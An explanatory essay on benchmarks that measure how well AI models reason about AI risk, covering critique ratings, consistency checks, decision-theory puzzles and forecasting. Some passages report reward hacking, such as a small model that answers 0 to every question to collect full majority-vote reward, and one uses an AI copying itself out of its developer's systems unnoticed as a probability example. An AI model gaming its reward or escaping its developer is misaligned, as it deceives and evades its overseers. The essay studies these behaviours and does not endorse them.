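In every row, the human raters were closer to the answer key than the best model of 2025 was. But the last two rows understate the raters' error, because the average includes each person's own final rating. With four raters, a person's distance from the average of the other three is about a third larger than from the average of all four. Correcting for this would raise the highest loss after discussion from 0.069 to about 0.09, still well below GPT-5's.

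Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the panel's final average. She rechecked most of them before seeing any other person's, and the gap fell to 0.077. More than a third of the original gap seems to have come from mistakes she could find herself. She had access to the AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but thought they helped little compared with looking again. When second experts are scarce, having the first expert recheck their ratings could be an easy way to improve an answer key.

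Most of the big disagreements came from reading a text differently, or from different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. After the discussion, the scores for the vast majority were within 0.3 of each other. Three large disagreements remained:

- The raters interpreted one item differently and went on finding each other's readings implausible.
- Another item turned on an intuition. A critic argues that someone born without legs is no more free to walk than someone whose government removed them at birth, so freedom can't depend only on what other people do. Cooper gave this 0.35 overall, and the others gave between 0.70 and 0.78.
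- In the third, a critic objects to forced ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods because people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed on whether anyone making such a proposal would have taken that into account. Their scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70.

This is a striking amount of agreement, given that participants in an earlier project were about as far apart after two months of debating AI risk as they were before. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. Cooper and colleagues hoped for this result, but it is a single case. To test it directly, researchers could have the same raters also estimate how likely each position is to be true, then compare how much they disagree about the conclusions with how much they disagree about the critiques.

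### Does thinking longer help?

Cooper and colleagues found that longer reasoning hardly helped the models of 2025. They compared ranking errors in ten pairs of models, with and without the "thinking" that developers train models to do before they answer. Thinking helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. The largest change in either direction was about 0.015, smaller than the margin of error of around 0.02 for most scores. The researchers' best guess was that training on easily verified problems hadn't carried over to conceptual ones.

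However, the prompt asked all the models to think step by step, so even those without the special training wrote out some reasoning. The comparison shows that the specially trained kind of thinking added little to ordinary written reasoning, not that reasoning is useless for judging arguments.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes a later project on the same data, includes the missing comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it gave a number immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller open model, the error fell only from 0.108 to 0.100. The evaluation was small, but it suggests that a strong model benefits from some reasoning. The 2025 finding was about models that are now old, and it may not hold for newer ones.

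### A correlation with a ceiling

For the August 2026 release, Cooper and colleagues changed the score again. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, describes it as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, times 100. If *mᵢ* is the model's rating of critique *i*, *hᵢ* is the experts' average for it, and *m̄* and *h̄* are the means over all critiques, the correlation is:

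*r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √( Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² )*

The correlation is 1 when the two sets of ratings rise and fall in exact proportion, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If the experts give three critiques 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has a perfect correlation. Using correlation removes the reward for timid ratings and the penalty for rating everything too harshly or too generously. But a model with a high correlation may still give 0.9 to an argument the experts would rate differently, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether a new argument is good enough to rely on.

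Even a perfect judge would not score 100, because the experts' ratings contain noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that such a judge would score roughly 85. In the standard model of such errors, each rating is the right score plus independent noise, and the highest possible correlation is the square root of the share of the variation that isn't noise. Since 0.85² is about 0.72, a ceiling of 85 means that about 28% of the variation in the recorded ratings is noise. In August 2026, the best models still scored well below 85.

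The ceiling applies only to a judge who cannot predict the noise. Cooper's habits as a rater affect nearly every item, so a model that had learned them could score above 85 without judging arguments any better. The estimate also leaves out errors that the raters share, because shared errors don't reduce agreement between raters.

Scores from different sources are hard to compare. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used a version of LMCA with 763 human-written critiques to check whether their training had side effects. They had to write their own rating instructions because the originals for all seven scores aren't public, and they warn that their losses aren't comparable with the published ones. They could still compare the same model before and after training. Training Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to be cautious with resources left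 its loss close to the original 0.318. Training it to adopt an unrelated personality raised the loss to 0.347.

### One main rater and her colleagues

The 2026 release has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques, so at most 679 critiques have more than one rating. The other 782 or more, over half the dataset, have only one, nearly always Cooper's. The 2025 paper mentioned plans to have more critiques rated or checked twice. The number of extra ratings has since grown, but the average number of ratings per critique has fallen from 1.53 to 1.46.

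Cooper and colleagues answer this worry mainly with the validation, in which other people's ratings are closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's are. That is good evidence against random error and personal quirks, but it does little to rule out biases the raters share. The four people who rated all 52 critiques now work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and all four helped write the paper. Any assumptions they share about decision theory or how AI will develop would also make their ratings more alike. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

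To test this, academic philosophers and people sceptical of AI risk could rate the same 52 critiques with the same rubric, without discussing them with the original panel. At 15 minutes per critique, this would take each person only 13 hours. If the outsiders' ratings came as close to the panel's average as its own members' ratings did before the discussion, there would be much less reason for the worry.

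### Can style give the answer away?

The language models' critiques are disproportionately weak, while the team's long ones are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognizing who wrote a text. Cooper and colleagues admit that this probably isn't hard and that it would make a high score meaningless. Hiding the source from the raters doesn't solve this, because they can often tell when an AI wrote something.

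The later project on training a judge suggests that untrained models don't use this shortcut. If anything, style misleads them in the opposite direction. In one of the project's test sets, the expert had scored 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones at 0.1 or below. Qwen 3.6-27B gave the model-written critiques 0.72 on average and the human-written ones 0.62. It gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques, but to only 10% of the human-written ones. Part of this difference may arise because the team deliberately included some model-written critiques that had fooled AI judges.

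Training on the ratings is riskier, because a model could learn that fluent AI prose usually gets a low score. After the project's researchers trained Qwen on the experts' ratings, it no longer gave any of the 58 critiques a score of 0.9 or more. They tested it on reworded critiques to see whether it had only learned to spot a style, and it kept its improvement. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets, though longer training helped on the one set where they tried it.

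So the model hadn't just memorized wording, but it could still have picked up cues that remain after a rewrite, such as length or the kinds of points AI systems tend to make. Adding good critiques by models and poor ones by experts, matched for length and topic, would make those cues much less useful.

### Reading the text and taking sides

Differences in interpretation are perhaps the biggest source of disagreements that discussion can't resolve. One of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld himself, and the raters disagreed about what its main conclusion was. How central an objection to one of its premises is depends on that conclusion. A related problem is that AI-written critiques sometimes make a correct point, then add an explanation that shows a misunderstanding of it, and raters have to decide how much credit the critique deserves.

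Some disagreements are about what a rater should assume. One position compares choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child with deafening a newborn. A critic answers that the first choice harms nobody, because the child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this reasoning appealing, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. A rater who judges the critique at first sight should score it higher than one who takes those objections into account.

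Under the rubric, raters should read a position fairly literally and, if it has several plausible meanings, give the most weight to the one least favorable to the critic. These conventions make ratings more consistent, but a model can lose points for following different ones that are just as reasonable.

In reply, Cooper and colleagues argue that these cases support their claim about context, since raters disagree most when the texts leave too much unsaid. They suggest using positions that call for more detailed critiques and adding guidance about background knowledge. That should improve the benchmark, but it won't help with most real arguments about AI risk, which are harder to grade than carefully prepared texts because they leave so much background unstated, such as their assumptions about how fast AI will improve.

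Some critiques also depend on the contested conclusion. If a position explicitly relies on the existence of God and the critic argues that there is no God, nobody can rate the critique's strength without taking a view on whether God exists. Arguments that appeal to intuition raise the same difficulty, because people who find an example convincing often already accept its conclusion. The raters tried to allow for what others would find intuitive, and Cooper and colleagues report that such cases caused much less disagreement than interpretation did. But raters who agree on a contested issue won't disagree about critiques that depend on it, so a panel of like-minded people would underestimate the problem.

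### From judging a critique to doing research

Researchers have to come up with arguments as well as judge them. Cooper and colleagues test the ability to come up with arguments by having a model grade new critiques of a position. The grader is given the rubric and the critiques of the same position that experts have already rated. These examples show the grader how the experts interpreted the position and which points they considered too obvious to count, the two things people disagree about most.

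The team describes the resulting grades as fairly accurate, though they are probably most reliable when the new critique resembles one the experts have rated. The rated examples help least with original objections, which are the most valuable thing a model could produce.

Someone could judge single critiques perfectly and still lack other skills that research requires. LMCA doesn't test whether they can see how the arguments in a debate combine, notice an objection that nobody has made, or choose a question worth arguing about. The example where Z follows from either X or Y shows why it matters how arguments combine. An objection to X and an objection to Y each have a centrality of about 1/3. If both succeed, the position loses all its support, even though the two scores add up to only 2/3.

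In 2025, the ranking of models on LMCA was similar to their ranking on general benchmarks, with newer and larger models usually ahead. Cooper and colleagues found this reassuring because they had worried that training models to please users might have made the models worse at judging arguments. But the similarity also means a higher LMCA score could reflect general ability more than a specific skill at conceptual reasoning.

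Researchers could test whether the scores predict good research by having a range of models write short papers on conceptual questions about AI risk, and having experts review them without knowing which model wrote which. The comparison would need to account for general ability. If two models did equally well at math and coding, and the one with the higher LMCA score wrote the better papers, then skill at judging critiques would be a useful guide to skill at the rest of conceptual research. This would work only if the reviewers agreed on which papers were better.

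## Can consistency tests and decision puzzles replace an answer key?

Every critique in LMCA needs an expert's rating. Cooper and colleagues have built two other benchmarks that don't rely on such ratings. ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers to related questions are logically compatible, and DTBench consists of decision puzzles whose answers follow from the stated assumptions. All three benchmarks count toward the team's Conceptual Reasoning Index.

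### Answers that can't all be right

Suppose a researcher asks a model how likely it is that an AI system will copy itself out of its developer's computers by 2035, and the model answers 20%. In a separate session, where the model can't see its first answer, she asks how likely it is that this will happen *and* that the developer will take more than a month to notice. This time the model answers 30%.

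Every future in which A and B both happen is a future in which A happens, so A can't be less likely than A and B together. The researcher has found a mistake without knowing anything about the future of AI. The 20% answer for A should be at least as high as the 30% answer for A and B, but it is 10 percentage points lower. At least one of the answers must therefore be off by at least 5 points, though she can't tell which.

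She could also make money from the mistake if the model had to bet at its own odds. She buys a ticket for 20 cents that pays a dollar if A happens, and sells one for 30 cents that pays a dollar if A and B both happen. This leaves her 10 cents ahead, and if she has to pay out on the second ticket, she collects the same amount on the first.

ACCoRD, short for Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains, applies such tests to conceptual questions. It contains close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all written by language models. Each constraint specifies how the answers to a set of questions must fit together. Some questions ask for probabilities, and others ask the model to rank options by preference. Rankings are inconsistent if, for example, a model prefers one policy to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

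An automated pipeline checked all the constraints. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 of them by hand, about 4% of the total, and only those count toward the index. People need to check because a constraint is valid only if the questions are related in the way it assumes. Suppose one question asks whether AI systems will lie to their developers, and another asks whether they will deceive their developers. An AI can deceive someone by saying only true things, so a model can answer 30% to the first and 40% to the second without being inconsistent. A careless constraint that required equal probabilities would wrongly count this as a mistake. Writing good constraints takes some conceptual reasoning, but once they exist, a program can score any number of models on them.

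### Finding mistakes in a better player

The method began as a way to evaluate models that are better than any person at a task. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested it on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. No person can reliably say whether the program's evaluation of a position is right. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so the evaluation should stay the same.

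The chess engine Leela was usually consistent. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and in about 80% of 200,000 positions the two ratings differed by no more than 0.05. In 0.09% of them, or about 180, the ratings differed by more than 0.5. An amateur who knows the rules can see that at least one of those two ratings must be badly wrong. Consistency tests are attractive for AI risk mainly because the person checking doesn't have to be as good as the model.

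Fluri and colleagues also tested language models, which did much worse. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. On a harder check, which used Bayes' rule to relate the probabilities of two events, its answers were seriously inconsistent in 58.8% of cases. In another experiment, the older GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail but would have granted it to someone with a worse criminal record.

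These models are old, but the experiments also revealed a weakness in the method: a model can improve on one consistency check without becoming more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, serious violations of the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious violations of a check that asked the same question in different words rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

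### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Forecasts are a good place to test whether consistency goes with accuracy, because the answers eventually arrive. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, gave ten kinds of check to forecasters built from eight language models. They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee herself, as in the example with the two tickets. If a model gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the violation is:

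*V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )*

If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the violation is about 0.010. If it gives them 89% and 1%, the violation is about 0.057, more than five times as large, even though both pairs miss 100% by ten points. The difference makes sense because a model that gives an event 89% should give its opposite 11%, which is eleven times the 1% it gave.

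Paleka and colleagues then compared the violations with Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Violations of a check on conditional probabilities had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Other checks were much less useful. The check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the less consistent forecasters were, if anything, more accurate.

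The high correlations are encouraging, but the set of forecasters was small. Paleka and colleagues also note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The two could therefore rise together even if consistency did not improve accuracy. In a further experiment that supports this reading, the researchers adjusted the forecasts of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, by asking it related questions and moving its answers toward a consistent set. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

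The example with A and B suggests why. The model could remove the contradiction by raising 20% to 30%, by lowering 30% to 20%, or by answering 0% to both questions. All three repairs pass the check, but at most one can be right about A.

### Consistent and wrong

An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistency doesn't prove that any answer is right. In this example, four models answer questions about the same A and B:

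| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| **Not A** | 98% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| **A and B** | 1% | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| **A without B** | 1% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| **Consistent?** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Models 1 and 2 disagree about as much as the sceptics and the concerned researchers in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, and no consistency check favours either of them. Model 3 answers 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues point out that this strategy passes several of their checks, including the one on opposites. It fails here because the last two probabilities add up to 100%, when they should add up to the probability of A, which Model 3 puts at 50%.

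Paleka and colleagues expect that a model would find it hard to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. But Model 4's answers obey every law of probability even though it knows nothing about AI, because it treats A and B as two independent coin flips. It does need to understand how the questions are related, which is harder with real questions than with letters. For instance, a model has to know that a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A high ACCoRD score is evidence that a model understands such relationships, but it doesn't show whether the model's views on AI risk are sensible. A low score is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning on the questions concerned.

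### Training a model to agree with itself

If consistency needs no answer key, developers can also train on it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of labels *D* with the highest score:

*U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)*

*I(D)* counts logical contradictions among the labels. *P(D)* measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, and *α* sets the balance between the two. The search usually starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and some that don't, especially early on. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels.

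One of their examples has four statements to mark true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four statements. Logic requires the first two to have different labels, and the last two as well, which leaves four ways. The model also identifies statements 2 and 4 as belonging together, so only two ways remain, and these are exact opposites. The model picks the one in which honesty and correct code are harmless, based on what it has already learned about the word "harmless" rather than on logic.

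The results were surprisingly good. This table compares the accuracy of models trained on their own labels with that of models trained on labels from outside:

| Task | Own labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which chatbot response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
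| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People scored only about 60% on the last task, so the method brought out an ability that human labels would have missed. Wen and colleagues also trained a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4 this way. On average, it did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's usual human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

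These are real successes, and a consistency check alone would achieve much less. Wen and colleagues attribute them mostly to predictability. Logical consistency mainly stops the search from giving every example the same label, which would make all the labels easy to predict. When they removed the logical constraints on the chatbot task, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

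The method can only bring out concepts that are already natural to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked a model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing, because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

For AI risk, a more worrying possibility is that the labels track the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that are more prominent to the model than truth and that people can't detect. A model labeling arguments about superhuman AI might sort them by whether they sound like the work of a respected researcher. Those labels could still be free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another. On the tasks in the table, Wen and colleagues could rule this out by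 comparing the labels with known answers.

### A cheap way to agree

A simpler way to train for consistency is majority voting. The model answers a question several times, and the training procedure rewards the attempts that give the most common answer. This works well when that answer is usually right. But a model that gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time will usually be rewarded for the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training pushes the model toward certainty in whichever answer it already favoured.

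*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model, trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards, settled on an answer that required no knowledge. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Because all its attempts ended in 0, it got full reward every time.

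Agreement can also rise in less obvious ways. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on competition math, using majority votes among its own answers in place of correct answers. Its answers came to agree with one another much faster than in training on correct answers, but its accuracy didn't rise to match. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the growing agreement. Researchers haven't settled when such training works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that it can help at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes.

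Training a model for coherence might lead it to something like a conspiracy theory, which is coherent but false. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) replies that a trained language model has already learned so much that most false theories conflict with some of it and score badly from the start. This is a good answer for questions about chemistry or history. It is weaker for questions about superhuman AI, because the training text contains no observations of such systems and includes detailed arguments from both sceptics and worried researchers. A model could adopt either side's view without contradicting many known facts.

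Better tests would make trivial consistency harder to achieve. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random for each question, or training a second AI to write the checks that the first is most likely to fail. Either method would catch a model that answers 0% or 50% to everything. The coin-flip model would still pass, because its answers don't contradict each other.

### Puzzles about copies and predictions

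DTBench instead uses questions that have correct answers, although they come from a contested part of philosophy. Its 407 scored multiple-choice questions concern situations where someone's decision is evidence about what others will do, because the others are copies of the decision-maker or have predicted the decision. These situations matter for AI because a developer can run many copies of the same model. Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions, and Cooper independently checked every answer.

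Here is a problem of this kind, with payoffs from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note on training models in such situations. You and a copy of yourself each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. You receive:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **You defect** | 2 | 0 |

Suppose that whichever option you choose, your copy has a 90% chance of choosing the same one. What do the two best-known theories of rational choice recommend?

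In *evidential decision theory*, your choice is evidence about what your copy does. If you cooperate, your copy probably does too, so your expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If you defect, it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Cooperating is therefore the rational choice under this theory.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates a choice only by what it causes, and your choice has no effect on your copy. If *c* is the chance that your copy cooperates, cooperating gives you *c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1, and defecting gives you 2*c*. Defecting is better by one point whatever *c* is, so the theory recommends it.

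A harder version of the question might be how similar the copies must be before the theories disagree. If the copy matches your choice with probability *m*, the expected payoffs under evidential decision theory are 2*m* − 1 for cooperating and 2 − 2*m* for defecting. These are equal when *m* is 0.75, and below that both theories recommend defecting.

A philosopher who thinks evidential decision theory is badly mistaken can still work out what it recommends. When a question specifies the payoffs, the probabilities and the theory, answering it takes only arithmetic and careful reading.

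If the question instead asks what you *should* do, the answer depends on which theory is right, and philosophers disagree about that. DTBench also has 130 questions of this kind. Epoch AI leaves them out of its published accuracy score because they have no objectively correct answers, but its data include how often each model's answers agree with evidential decision theory.

The research note on Kimi gives another reason to keep attitudes out of the score. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the dilemma and graded each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15 attempts at the same version. If half of the 16 attempts cooperate, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07, while each defector averages about 1.07. Training compares each attempt with the group's average, so it favours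 defecting, even though a group earns more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory the correct one. On the attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and two switched the other way. The researchers designed the set-up to make the effect easy to find, so ordinary training may have a much smaller effect. But rewarding certain choices changed the model's philosophical view without giving it a new argument. If a benchmark treated one of the theories as correct, developers could raise their models' scores the same way.

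By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had answered 98% of DTBench's scored questions correctly. Random guessing would get 40%, and Cooper and colleagues think a perfect score is at or very close to 100%. With 407 questions, the margin of error around 98% is about 1.4 points either way, and only 2 points are left to gain. DTBench can still identify weak models, but it is nearly *saturated*, meaning that the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can hardly show whether a new leading model is better than the last.

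Models can therefore reliably answer questions about copies and predictions when someone has fixed the assumptions. Research on how AI systems will interact also requires choosing those assumptions, such as how closely two copies with different instructions will match, before anyone can derive an answer.

### What the index adds up

The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of the three benchmarks: 60% LMCA, 20% ACCoRD and 20% DTBench. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. LMCA's ceiling is about 85, while a model could get 100 on the other two, so the highest score one could expect is:

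*0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91*

Claude Opus 5 had the top score on August 10, 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate in about a year, but were very unsure when ACCoRD would.

The three parts measure a model's agreement with a few experts, its agreement with itself, and its accuracy on puzzles, so adding them up requires deciding how much each counts. Under these weights, 10 points on LMCA count as much as 30 on ACCoRD. Suppose two models both get 95 on DTBench. One gets 70 on LMCA and 45 on ACCoRD, and the other gets 60 and 75. Both have an index score of 70, but someone who wants help with judging arguments should choose the first.

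How much each benchmark counts toward the index also affects the trend. A model that went from guessing to 98% on DTBench would gain about 19 index points without getting any better at judging arguments. Models have little room left to improve on DTBench, so the trend can continue only if they improve on the other two benchmarks.

A single number would be easier to defend if the same underlying ability drove all three scores. This is plausible because AI benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different fields, such as math and coding, correlated at least as strongly as those from the same field. But if one ability does drive all three scores, the index, like LMCA alone, may mostly reflect general ability.

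Some evidence suggests that the index measures something more. Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but not on this one. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 refused to answer some questions and Opus 5 answered them instead. A more informative test would be whether, among models with equal math and coding scores, those that do better on LMCA also do better on ACCoRD. If they don't, the benchmarks measure separate skills, and averaging them hides which skill a model has.

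Cooper and colleagues plan to retire saturated benchmarks and may change the weights. If they dropped DTBench and kept the relative weights of the other two, the ceiling would fall from 91 to about 89. Assuming Opus 5 does as well on DTBench as Fable 5, its score would fall from 73.6 to about 68 without any change in the model.

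## Do good forecasting records show who reasons well about AI risk?

One model can give an event a 2% chance and another can give it 40%, and both can pass every consistency test. Only the outcome can show which was closer. In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities, and the organizers wait to score them against what happens. If people who forecast well also reason well about AI risk, their forecasting records could show whose judgement to trust.

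### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. Over *n* questions, it is:

*Brier score = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²*

Here *pᵢ* is the forecast for question *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything always gives a score of 0.25.

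If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first part is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so being too extreme or too cautious worsens the expected score. The second part comes from luck, which no forecaster can avoid, and it makes short records unreliable. Suppose 38 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 60%. The second forecaster still gets the better score nearly one time in four. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes more than 200 questions.

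### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters still thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, with median estimates of 0.38% and 0.074%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid for persuasive arguments.

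The experts weren't a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, since most of the experts had already formed a view.

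These forecasts can't be scored until 2100, so the organizers also had participants predict one another's answers. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates for every risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that participants who were highly concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by feedback.

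That may be right, but someone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable AI should show the same pattern, with ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. A person can also be right about AI while misjudging how many others agree.

### What had happened by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

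| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here but worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which turned out to be a good guess only about AI. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

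The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including AI risk, were all close to zero.

This result rules out a strong link more convincingly than a modest one. A score from 38 questions is a rough measure of skill. If, say, only 30% of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would produce a correlation of only about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3) between scores and risk estimates. With 169 people, chance can produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction.

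The AI questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because their outcomes were linked. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance to a surge in language models' abilities, and that a surge would produce all four results in the table. If the results were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of all four would be 1 in 10,000, and her judgement would look terrible. But because one surge explains all four, she was surprised only once, by an event she had given a 10% chance.

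### Models have nearly caught up with the best forecasters

ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced, tests models on events that haven't happened yet. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. "Dataset" questions come from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Results appear as a Brier Index:

*Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)*

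A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50, and one who always gives 69% to whatever then happens gets 69.

Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that in July 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast had the highest score, 69.3, and the company's own model was fourth, with 67.7. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters.

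One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the benchmark has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions they never saw. The institute planned a new round for fall 2026. Good Judgment, a company whose business is superforecasting, published superforecasters' objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One was that with so many AI entries, some will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck.

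On market questions, all forecasters, including the humans, are given the current market price, and copying it is a good strategy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at 527 entries, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, and found none that reliably beat the price. A good score on these questions may therefore show mainly that a forecaster knows when to trust a crowd. A crowd's price would be a poor guide to the risk of human extinction because nobody could collect on a winning bet on extinction.

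By mid-2026, AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters on questions of this kind, but their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 are no easier to check than people's.

### Predicting which research idea will work

Questions about research results are closer to those in AI safety. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models and people can tell which of two research ideas will work better. Each question gives a research goal and two methods, such as two ways to get a chatbot to break its rules. The correct answer is the method that did better on more benchmarks. The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers, left the results out of the descriptions, and compared only methods that the same paper had tested. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

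Before training, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, got 51.9% right. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a model got credit only if it picked the right idea both times, so guessing at random would score 25%. After training on the older pairs, and with a tool that looked up related papers, GPT-4.1 got 77%.

For a human comparison, the researchers recruited 25 specialists in language processing. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs from their own research areas.

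| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
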